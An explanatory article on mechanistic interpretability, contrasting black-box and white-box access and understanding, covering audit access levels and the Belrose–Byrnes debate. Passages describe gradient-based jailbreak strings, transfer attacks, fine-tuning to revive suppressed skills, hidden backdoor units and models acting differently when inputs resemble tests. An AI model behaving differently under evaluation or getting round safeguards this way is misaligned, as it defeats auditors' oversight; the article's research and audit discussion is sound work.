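# Mechanistic Interpretability: White-Box Understanding and Black-Box Models

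## What a neural network contains, and what black-box and white-box access mean

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network's internal parts produce its output. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process, and much less from rules a programmer wrote. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain billions of these numbers. Anyone with a copy of a model can print them all, but nobody can yet fully explain how the numbers in a large model lead to its answers, so people often call such models black boxes.

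The opposite of a black box is a white box, and AI researchers use these terms in two ways that are easy to confuse. Sometimes they describe access. White-box access lets a person read and change a model's internals, while black-box access only lets them send it inputs and read its outputs. At other times the terms describe understanding, meaning whether anyone knows how the internals produce the model's behaviour. A person can have complete white-box access to a model and still understand very little about how it works. Access is easier to define, but defining it first requires some idea of what a network contains.

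### Weights, activations and training

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias (usually counted among the weights), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Weights set how strongly one part of the network affects another, and after training they stay the same for every input. Activations exist only while the network processes a particular input, and they change from one input to the next.

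Engineers arrange neurons in layers, and each layer's activations become the next layer's inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and their neurons hidden units, because their values aren't part of the output. Without ReLU or a similar step, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

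Two hidden units are enough to show all of this at work. Network A takes two numbers, a and b, and computes:

- h1 = ReLU(a − b)
- h2 = ReLU(b − a)
- output = h1 + h2

The weights into h1 are 1 (for a) and −1 (for b), the weights into h2 are −1 and 1, and both weights into the output are 1. The biases are zero. On the input (5, 3), h1 is ReLU(2) = 2, h2 is ReLU(−2) = 0, and the output is 2. On the input (3, 7), h1 is ReLU(−4) = 0, h2 is ReLU(4) = 4, and the output is 4. The six weights were the same in both runs, while the hidden activations changed from (2, 0) to (0, 4). Each time the output is the absolute difference |a − b|, because h1 computes the difference when a is larger, h2 computes it when b is larger, and the other unit outputs zero.

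A person picked the weights of network A, but in practice a training program sets them, using a method called gradient descent. The weights start out random. The program runs the network on examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For each weight, it then calculates how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process.

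Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and computes w × x, and the only training example has x = 2 with a correct answer of 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, w rises by 1.6 to 2.6, the output becomes 5.2, and the error falls to 0.64. One more step takes w to 2.92 and the error to about 0.03. Training a large model uses the same procedure with billions of weights and trillions of words of text, and nobody decides what any given weight is for.

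### The transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Text enters a transformer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, and this list then travels through the layers of the network, with each layer adding something to it. Researchers call the running list the residual stream. There is one for every position in the text, and if x stands for its current contents, a typical layer does two things:

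- x ← x + (what the attention heads compute)
- x ← x + (what the MLP layer computes)

Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three tables of weights to get three shorter lists, the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and every earlier position, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. It then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by another table of weights, and adds the result to the stream. For example, if a head at "it" in the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired" gives a share of 0.9 to "cat", then most of what the head adds at "it" is information from "cat".

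The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer runs separately at each position, so each of its neurons has one activation per position. It is the same kind of network as network A but much wider, with one set of weights leading from the stream into a row of hidden neurons and another leading from the neurons back into the stream. Many models replace ReLU with a smoother function of similar shape.

After the last layer, a final table of weights turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The software picks the next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still often study, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons. Its residual stream is 768 numbers wide,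 and it has about 124 million weights. The largest current models have thousands of times as many weights.

Language models get most of their training from predicting the next token of existing text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on much smaller sets of chosen examples to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

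### Where the two terms come from

Engineers discussed black boxes long before anyone applied the term to language models. Petrick's *Building the Black Box* traces how the cyberneticians of the 1950s and 1960s, who studied control and communication in machines and living things, borrowed the idea from electronic engineers and extended it to systems as complicated as the brain.

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) probably contains the fullest early treatment of the black box. Ashby imagined an experimenter faced with a box that has fallen from a flying saucer. At 11.18 the experimenter does nothing and the box hums. At 11.19 the experimenter pushes a switch and the note goes up. Ashby argued that the record of inputs and outputs contains everything anyone can learn about the box in this way, and that analysis can only rearrange that record. In one of his worked examples, the box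 has two input settings, α and β, and four output states. After 17 observations, the experimenter can predict what follows seven of the eight combinations of state and input. The eighth, state g with input β, never came up, so the record gives no basis for predicting what follows it.

Filling that gap would still not determine what is inside the box. Ashby's example was an electrical circuit that conducts only when two relays are both switched on. Indefinitely many wirings behave this way, and he concluded that "the behaviour does not specify the connexions uniquely."

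The physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge later gave the idea a general mathematical form. *A General Black Box Theory* (Bunge, 1963) treats a box's response as a generally non-linear function of its input. Bunge called the theory "superficial" because it ignores the structure of the box. The word mainly describes the theory's scope, since a theory that ignores structure can apply equally to physical, biological and social systems. His stated aim was to show both what such an outside view can do and what its limits are.

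In this literature, white boxes were at first things people built. Wiener (1948) defined "black box" and "white box" in a footnote added to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics*. A black box performs a definite operation on its input, but we need not know anything about the structure that performs it. The designer of a white box has built in the relation between input and output according to a definite structural plan. Wiener wanted to feed the same random noise into an unknown circuit and a set of white boxes, and to adjust the white boxes until together they did the same job as the circuit. He said the copy would match the circuit only in operation, and that its internal structure might be "vastly different".

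Software engineers gave the two terms a more practical meaning. In NIST's *black box testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the tester examines what a program does without looking at its internals. The tester in NIST's *White Box Testing* has "explicit and substantial knowledge of the internal structure" of the program. According to IEEE's *Glass Box Testing*, such a tester reads the code, maps the paths execution can take through it, and picks inputs to exercise particular branches. The tester can then state how much of the program the tests have covered. The rules for airborne software require one demanding form of this coverage at the highest assurance level.

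Wiener's and NIST's definitions of a white box both involve knowing how the system works, since Wiener's designer has a plan and NIST's tester understands the code. When AI researchers borrowed the terms, they mostly kept the idea of being able to look inside. Whether readable weights make a network a white box in the older sense is a separate question.

### Levels of access

The usual reference for the AI version of the terms is Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An audit here is a structured evaluation of an AI system, often by outsiders, to find risks or check claims about it. They distinguish five kinds of access:

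- Black-box access lets auditors design inputs, run the system on them and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, for instance some activations or the probabilities of the output tokens.
- White-box access is full access, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune.
- De facto white-box access lets auditors run any procedure they like on the model, but indirectly, so that they cannot copy the weights. The model might stay on the developer's servers while auditors submit code to run on it.
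- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the system and uses it, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

The table, condensed from one by Casper and colleagues, shows what an auditor can do at each level of access. Grey-box access varies widely, and the grey column is for an auditor who sees output probabilities and little else.

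| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks carried over from another model, search without gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks that use output probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks that use gradients or alter activations, mechanistic interpretability, fine-tuning | no | no | yes | yes | no |
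| Copying the weights | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Review of methods, data, source code and internal test results | no | no | no | no | yes |

An "attack" here is an input designed to make the system fail. Attacks carried over from another model count as black-box, but they depend on white-box access to that other model. The attacker uses the gradients of a model with public weights to find an input that makes it fail, then tries the same input on a closed model. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way.

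They argue against relying on queries, first because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and so have to guess which ones matter. These guesses have missed failures that ordinary test sets don't contain, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on a different behaviour). Ashby's unobserved eighth combination is the same problem on a much smaller scale. The choice of inputs also affects the result. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning, and a developer who knows the test in advance can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw.

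A user with black-box access can also query only the system as a whole. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that screens its outputs, and the user often can't tell which. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't resolve this, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the process that produced those decisions.

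An auditor can show that a model has a failure by finding a query that produces it, but no finite number of successful queries can show that there is no failure, unless the auditor assumes something more about the system. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. An auditor who is limited to queries and worries that a model panders to users' politics can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do this, the model has no information about the user's politics to tailor its answers to. Failing to find such a classifier would be better evidence than any number of transcripts, although the classifiers tried may have been too weak, and the paper concedes that such methods are imperfect.

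Most of this is a survey of other people's results. The team included three researchers at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers and would benefit from deeper access. That interest doesn't affect whether the argument about queries is sound. Measuring how much more white-box methods find in practice requires experiments that give both kinds of method the same task.

### The case for black-box access as a minimum

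In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that what an auditor needs most is the ability to query the finished model. The same training data, training procedure, or "skeleton" (the model's architecture without the weights) is compatible with many different finished models, which may differ in accuracy or fairness. Auditors who have only the training data can find grounds for suspicion, but they can't attribute any particular behaviour to the system that people will use without querying it. Cen and Alur liken black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to also being able to inspect every component.

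They also see practical advantages. Queries expose few trade secrets, and the same test works on systems with different designs, even after a developer changes the architecture. Auditors can test situations that haven't arisen yet. A program, they argue, also gives an auditor the same results it would give in use, whereas the staff of a hiring department can behave better during an inspection.

That last claim now looks too strong. A language model may respond differently when its input resembles a test, and Apollo Research raised this worry about the low rates of deception it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cen and Alur do list as an open problem how to guarantee that an audit's evidence reflects the deployed system.

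The two papers disagree less than their titles might suggest, since a kind of access can be necessary without being sufficient. Cen and Alur's own mathematics helps to show where queries run out. They write a requirement as a function g of the system f, and call the system compliant when g(f) ≤ 0. For a hiring tool that must select from two groups at similar rates,

g(f) = |selection rate for group 1 − selection rate for group 2| − η,

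where η is the largest gap the auditor will allow. If η is 0.05 and the rates are 0.30 and 0.22, then g is 0.03 and the tool fails. Both rates are averages, and an auditor can estimate an average by running enough applications through the tool. Cen and Alur therefore doubt that New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software, which concerns outcomes, calls for anything deeper than black-box access once the auditor knows what the pool of applicants looks like.

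The same framework covers requirements on the worst case, with g(f) = (the largest harm over all inputs in some set) − η. Sampling is a poor way to estimate a maximum. If one input in a million triggers the failure, 10,000 random queries have about a 1% chance of including it. Discrimination in hiring is usually a matter of average behavior, but auditors of the most capable models mainly look for worst-case failures such as jailbreaks, backdoors and help with weapons.

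The burden of proof also matters. If the auditor presumes compliance until the evidence shows otherwise, the developer has no reason to disclose anything. Cen and Alur note that reversing the presumption gives the developer a motive to volunteer evidence.

### What outside evaluators have had

Outsiders who test leading models have mostly worked by querying them. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary external audit of a state-of-the-art model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation. Two years later, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found some improvement. Some evaluators had seen the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and some had more time than before. Black-box access was still common, and evaluators often had only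 days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside-the-box information can also be minimal. The evaluation group METR received a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

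Governments have had somewhat more success getting early access to AI models than securing a legal right to it. The AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public for fear of what it could do to computer networks. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its findings came out six days after the announcement. These arrangements were still voluntary in August 2026, when the British AI minister defended the system but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent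 Security Incidents* (2026).

Developers have reason to be cautious, since even output probabilities can reveal facts about a model's architecture, and a leak of the weights would be irreversible. De facto white-box access is the obvious compromise, and Casper and colleagues also suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. But in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported report from the defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) found no consensus on what minimum access for evaluators means. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

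Definitions of black-box, grey-box and white-box access vary between documents. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, and reserve "white-box" for evaluators who can also rewrite the loss function. They class the raw chain of thought as black-box, while Hurel and colleagues class it as grey-box. The term "grey-box access" is therefore not very informative without a list of what the evaluator could do.

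### Using the internals without explaining them

Gradient attacks and fine-tuning are two of the most useful things auditors do with white-box access, and neither requires understanding how the model works.

A gradient attack works like training, except that it changes the input and keeps the weights fixed. On network A at the input (5, 3), the slope of the output is +1 with respect to a and −1 with respect to b. An attacker who wants a larger output therefore raises a and lowers b. Moving to (6, 2) raises the output from 2 to 4. The attacker doesn't need to know that network A computes a difference, and the same method applies to a network with a hundred billion weights. Tokens in text can't be raised by a small amount, so one common approach uses the gradient to pick promising token swaps and then tries them. The result is often a string of gibberish that makes a model comply with a request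 it would normally refuse. The string proves that the safeguard can fail, but it doesn't show an auditor which heads or neurons made up the safeguard, or why these particular tokens defeat it.

Fine-tuning can test for abilities that earlier safety training may have hidden. The auditor trains the model a little further on a few harmful examples and checks whether a dangerous skill comes back. If it does, the skill was probably there all along, which is useful to know before a release. But gradient descent has changed the weights, as it did in the developer's training, and both the original and the new weights remain unexplained.

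## Does being able to read every weight make a network a white box?

In September 2023 Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued that it does. Her essay *AI pause will likely backfire* opposed a moratorium on AI research. One of her reasons for optimism was that AI systems, unlike human brains, are white boxes, which should make it easier to give them the goals we intend. She and Quintin Pope made a similar case later that year in *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

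### The white box argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can read and change every number inside it.
2. A system is a white box if people can read and change all of its internals.
3. So neural networks are white boxes, and people can control them more reliably than they can control one another.

Belrose supported the first premise by contrasting networks with brains. Brain scans pick up only coarse traces of neural activity, such as blood flow, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Parents therefore have to shape children from the outside, with role models, rewards and punishments. These usually work, but children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. Belrose argued that if we could see and edit a whole brain, we could calculate which changes to its synapses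 would produce the behaviour we wanted, as gradient descent already does for neural networks. She called networks a special kind of computer program and wrote that we can "analyze and manipulate computer programs however we want at essentially no cost."

The first premise is true for anyone with white-box access. The second is a choice about how to use a word, and most of the dispute was about that choice.

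Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a trained model is like a computer program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. Being able to view the code helps, but it doesn't make the program a white box. He compared Belrose's "no cost" to walking past a dumpster containing a suitcase full of money. In a sense you could take the money for free, but you don't know it's there. Mechanistic interpretability researchers spend months on their projects, so analysis clearly takes effort.

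Belrose replied that running a gradient-based optimiser takes very few resources, and that she thought this was sufficient for good-enough alignment. She described her own interpretability work as an added benefit.

Byrnes then raised the example of a terabyte of compiled code, which anyone can inspect bit by bit but almost nobody could follow. He expected most software engineers to call it closer to a black box. Belrose answered that the code was a white box in a minimal sense, but that gradients make a network easier to reshape than compiled code. Byrnes thought that how easily people can reshape a system has hardly anything to do with whether it is a white box. A black box can have many knobs on the outside. An old thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted, yet anyone can learn how its metal strip works in 30 seconds.

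The same misunderstanding came up over the joint essay. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (So8res, 2023) wrote that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, which had almost nothing to do with mechanistic interpretability. Pope said the claim was that white-box optimisation controls a system better than black-box optimisation, even if the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works.

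Belrose and Pope were talking about white-box access and what an optimiser can do with it, while Byrnes and Soares were talking about understanding, so both sides can be right about their own subject. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes offered two statements he hoped everyone could accept. First, if a language model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, it might take him decades to give a satisfying answer to why it didn't output "banana", whereas the designers of an aeroplane that tends to pitch left in low air pressure could probably explain the fault fairly quickly. Second, people can view all of a language model's weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, which they can't do even with a mouse. He suggested that everyone stop using the words "black box" and "white box" and say what they meant. He thought neither statement was enough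 by itself to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

### Does access give control?

Networks are easier to control only if developers can both change the weights and know that the changes produced the intended behaviour in situations that training didn't cover. Belrose answered that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick". She argued that because its calculation includes all of a model's thoughts, it would detect a secret plan to kill someone and almost surely make such plans less likely.

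This is too strong a description of the algorithm. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change to it would alter the loss on the training examples. Suppose we add a third unit, h3 = ReLU(a − 100), to network A, whose two hidden units compute |a − b|, and the new unit contributes 10 × h3 to the output. If a is below 100 in every training example, h3 is always zero, and the slope of the loss is zero for each weight into or out of it, so standard gradient descent will leave the unit as it is. On the input (150, 150) the correct answer is 0, but h3 is 50 and the network outputs 500. A person could spot this problem by reading the weights, even though an optimiser couldn't detect it from those training examples.

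Belrose was also optimistic because gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well. A secret plan that does nothing for performance requires extra machinery, and in a passage that Byrnes quotes, she and Pope argued that training could dismantle this machinery and reuse it for something that improves performance. They may be right that this usually happens, and the example with h3 doesn't show that training would ever create such a unit. But their claim is about what training tends to produce, and it needs its own evidence. Byrnes offered people as a counterexample, since they can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains necessarily overwriting it, although he suspected that the brain's learning method is cruder than gradient descent.

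Soares agreed that having the weights is a reason for hope, but thought the slow pace of interpretability research undermined that hope. He also worried because he expected anyone who began to understand a network's internals to see ways to make it more capable well before they saw how to align it.

### Finer notions of transparency

Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed narrower terms than "white box" that are easier to apply to a particular system. Network A, a large language model, and a small decision tree are useful test cases. A decision tree is a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. This one marks a patient's case urgent if their systolic blood pressure is above 180. Otherwise, it assigns patients over 65 a follow-up and sends the rest home.

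Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three kinds of transparency:

- A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
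- It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the learning algorithm, for instance well enough to prove that training will converge to a unique solution.

The small tree and network A are simulatable. GPT-2 small isn't, even though it is tiny by current standards. Producing one token takes roughly one multiplication for each of its 124 million weights, so a person doing one multiplication per second without a break would need about four years. Lipton admitted that "reasonable time" is subjective, but human abilities are limited enough that reasonable thresholds differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

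Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. A decision tree 20 questions deep can have about a million endpoints. Each prediction takes only 20 comparisons, but nobody can take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggested separating a model's size from the computation needed for one prediction, and argued that a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees for this reason.

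A model is decomposable if each of its parts can be described in plain words. The tree's questions already are, and in network A, h1 measures how far a exceeds b. Most weights in a language model have no such description. Lipton warned against trusting the parts too readily even when they seem to make sense. In a linear model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight is easy to read either way, but a reader who took it as the vaccine's effect could get the direction wrong.

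Algorithmic transparency is about training, so a model can have it even if its trained form is hard to follow. Linear models have it, but deep networks don't. The term doesn't really apply to network A, because a person chose its weights. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses the same term differently, for models whose mathematical process from input to output is "fully open" to scrutiny. By that definition, any language model with public weights and code would seem to qualify, even if nobody understood how it worked.

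#### Opacity to whom?

Philosophers of science met a similar problem in computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

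Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time. Network A is opaque to someone who has seen only its outputs, and stops being opaque once that person has read its weights and worked out what the two hidden units do. A large language model is opaque to everyone at present. Whether it is essentially opaque depends on which elements count as relevant. It is if every multiplication counts, because no human could know them all, but if only the main steps of the computation count, the opacity may be temporary. Humphreys said that relevance depends on the kind of process, and noted that one person may consider a step in a proof essential while another finds it too trivial to mention.

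He also quoted the physicist Steven Weinberg on a glass of water. A computer that followed every molecule would produce a mountain of tape, and a reader would still have to work out how to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. A complete log of a language model's activations presents a similar difficulty. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* argues that opacity comes in degrees. This view seems to fit language models better, since researchers have explained some parts of them and not others.

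#### Creel's three forms

Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that Humphreys put too much weight on following a process step by step. In principle, anyone can trace any program this way, although a long one might take more than a lifetime. Someone who finished might still not understand how the steps interact. Creel has a related worry about Lipton's simulatability. It is unclear whether he meant it to apply to every possible path through a model. If one path is enough, a person might trace only a path that immediately prints an error message.

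Creel separated three things that a person might know:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

She argued that any of these can occur without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody could discover this by studying the algorithm or the code. Functional transparency can fail even when people wrote every line, as climate models show. Programmers add local fixes, or kludges, that make the model work but have no theoretical basis, and eventually the program may no longer carry out the algorithm described on paper.

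Machine learning involves a training algorithm and the algorithm that the trained network carries out. Creel observed that, at least for a smaller network, someone with the weights and an input could trace every neuron's response and predict the output. That person still wouldn't know how the learned algorithm produces the result, or how much each neuron contributed. She concluded that we lack functional transparency for deep networks.

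Applied to the three test cases, the notions give roughly these results:

| Notion | Small decision tree | Network A | Large language model, with white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | yes | yes | no |
| Decomposability | yes | yes | for some parts |
| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton's sense) | depends on the training method | doesn't apply | no |
| Free of epistemic opacity | yes | yes, after analysis | no |
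| Functional transparency | yes | yes | for the training algorithm, but mostly not for the learned one |
| Structural transparency | yes | yes | for the code, but mostly not for the weights |
| Run transparency | yes | yes | largely |

White-box access helps most with run transparency, because an engineer can log every activation, repeat the run and check the hardware. Being able to read the weights isn't enough to make any other entry in the last column a plain "yes".

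### The missing level

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information, and these levels make the gap easier to locate. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the input and output, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers how a physical device carries out those steps.

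For network A, the computational level is the distance between two numbers. The algorithm is to subtract each number from the other, replace any negative result with zero, and add. The implementation is the six weights and whatever computer does the arithmetic. The levels are partly independent, because a different algorithm can compute the same thing. A network that also had direct connections from input to output could calculate

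b − a + 2 × ReLU(a − b).

On (5, 3) this gives −2 + 4 = 2, and on (3, 7) it gives 4 + 0 = 4, the same outputs as network A. But this network starts with b − a and corrects the answer when a is larger. As with Ashby's relay circuits, we can't tell from behaviour alone which method a network uses.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies Marr's levels to neural networks. The implementation is matrix multiplication with the model's weights. We know essentially everything about it formally, but we usually don't know the algorithm. The computational level can also be unclear, since "predict the next token" describes what training rewarded without identifying the smaller problems a model solves when, for example, it finishes a proof.

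Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out how odd it is that interpretability researchers start with a network's exact mathematics but still have to run experiments to find out what it does. Physicists usually observe something first and then look for the mathematics that describes it. Interpretability researchers can also take exact measurements, repeat any experiment perfectly, and intervene anywhere in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body. That knowledge would be an enormous advantage, but the biologist would still have to work out how the body functions.

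### A neuroscientist's view of a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much a neuroscientist could learn about a system from complete data. They simulated the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles, while it ran the start of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each game as a "behaviour" and analysed the recordings with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. The chip's design is well understood, so they could compare their findings with how it really works.

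"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled a simulated chip's transistors one at a time as it ran video games. Disabling some of them stopped only one game from starting. These transistors carried out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and had no special connection to any game, but a researcher could have mistaken one for a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of some transistors also tracked the brightness of the most recent pixel, although they were only indirectly related to brightness. Other methods picked out real features, such as the chip's clock signal. But the analyses didn't recover engineers' description of the chip as a set of registers, adders and control circuits that work together to carry out instructions.

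The study is good evidence that complete recordings and standard analyses can fail to produce understanding, even of a system much simpler than a brain. This matters for neural networks because interpretability researchers also switch off components and look for activity that correlates with something in the input. Those methods can lead them to mistake a general-purpose component for one dedicated to a single behavior, as with the Donkey Kong transistor.

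Jonas and Kording's study of the 6502 chip doesn't show that neural networks are beyond understanding. People understand the 6502, and the simulation itself relied on a reconstruction of the chip's wiring from microscope photographs. The study also covered only three behaviours and used methods designed for the limited data that brains provide. With a neural network, researchers can choose millions of inputs and replace any activation with another. On the other hand, people designed the 6502, so it had an orderly structure for a good enough method to find, while a trained network may be less orderly.

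### Building models that need no explanation

Cynthia Rudin's answer to black boxes is to avoid building them where the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she uses "black box" both for models too complicated for people to understand and for models that companies keep secret. One of her main examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She compares it with a short list of rules that a computer learned from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is

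- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

If none of its rules apply, the model predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from a Florida county. A defendant can check them by hand and point out an error in the record.

Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful to it. If a simple explanation matched the original model on every input, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches on 90% of inputs, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the user may not know which ones. LIME, a popular technique, explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near one input. Near (5, 3), network A behaves exactly like a − b, so that formula would be a perfect local explanation. But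 at (3, 7), a − b gives −4, while the network outputs 4.

Reading a model can also expose a mistake that does not show up in its accuracy scores. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. Using the model to decide who needed treatment would have taken away the care that lowered these patients' risk of death.

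Lipton's paper came out three years before Rudin's, but it contains two of the main objections to her position. First, simple types of model aren't always easier to understand. To match a deep network, a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs, and then its weights refer to quantities that mean little to anyone. Second, Lipton worried that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model able to match human abilities on complex tasks, and that a demand for transparency could hold back improvements in medical care. But he shared Rudin's suspicion of post-hoc explanations, which developers can tune to be plausible and misleading.

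How much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model depends on the task and has to be measured. Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as age and number of prior offences, where she argues that simple models often do as well as complicated ones. For images, she points to networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with typical parts of training examples. These networks are easier to follow than an ordinary image classifier, but their comparisons still depend on layers that nobody has fully explained.

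Rudin's rule-list approach doesn't obviously extend to general-purpose language models, since nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that can hold a conversation or debug a program. Some researchers are training language models with sparse weights to make their wiring easier to read. For the models people already use, any mechanistic explanation has to come after training. Her objection to unfaithful explanations applies to these explanations too, although researchers can at least compare a proposed mechanism with the network's internals as well as its outputs.

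## What counts as a mechanistic account

A mechanistic account explains something by describing the parts that produce it, what each part does and how the parts fit together. Biologists have long explained things this way, and philosophers of science had worked out much of what such an explanation requires before anyone applied the idea to language models.

### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

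In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) defined a mechanism as entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is how one neuron signals to another. The first neuron releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second neuron and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, drifting and binding are activities. Organisation matters because the neurons have to be close together and the steps have to happen in order.

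"Thinking about Mechanisms" gives activities equal standing with entities because a list of things doesn't explain a change. Pneumonia disappears because of something penicillin does, so naming the drug leaves the explanation unfinished. A complete description runs from start to finish without gaps. In a mechanism drawn as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and an arrow that nobody can spell out is a gap.

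Mechanisms can also contain other mechanisms, since each part may have working parts of its own. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) reproduces a diagram from a 2007 book by Carl Craver that shows a whole system and its behaviour at the top, with the parts and their activities below. Scientists stop breaking a mechanism down when they reach components that their field treats as unproblematic. For network A, which computes |a − b|, the parts are the two hidden units, and the activities are subtracting, replacing negative numbers with zero, and adding. Describing the computer's transistors would tell us nothing more about why the output is the distance between a and b.

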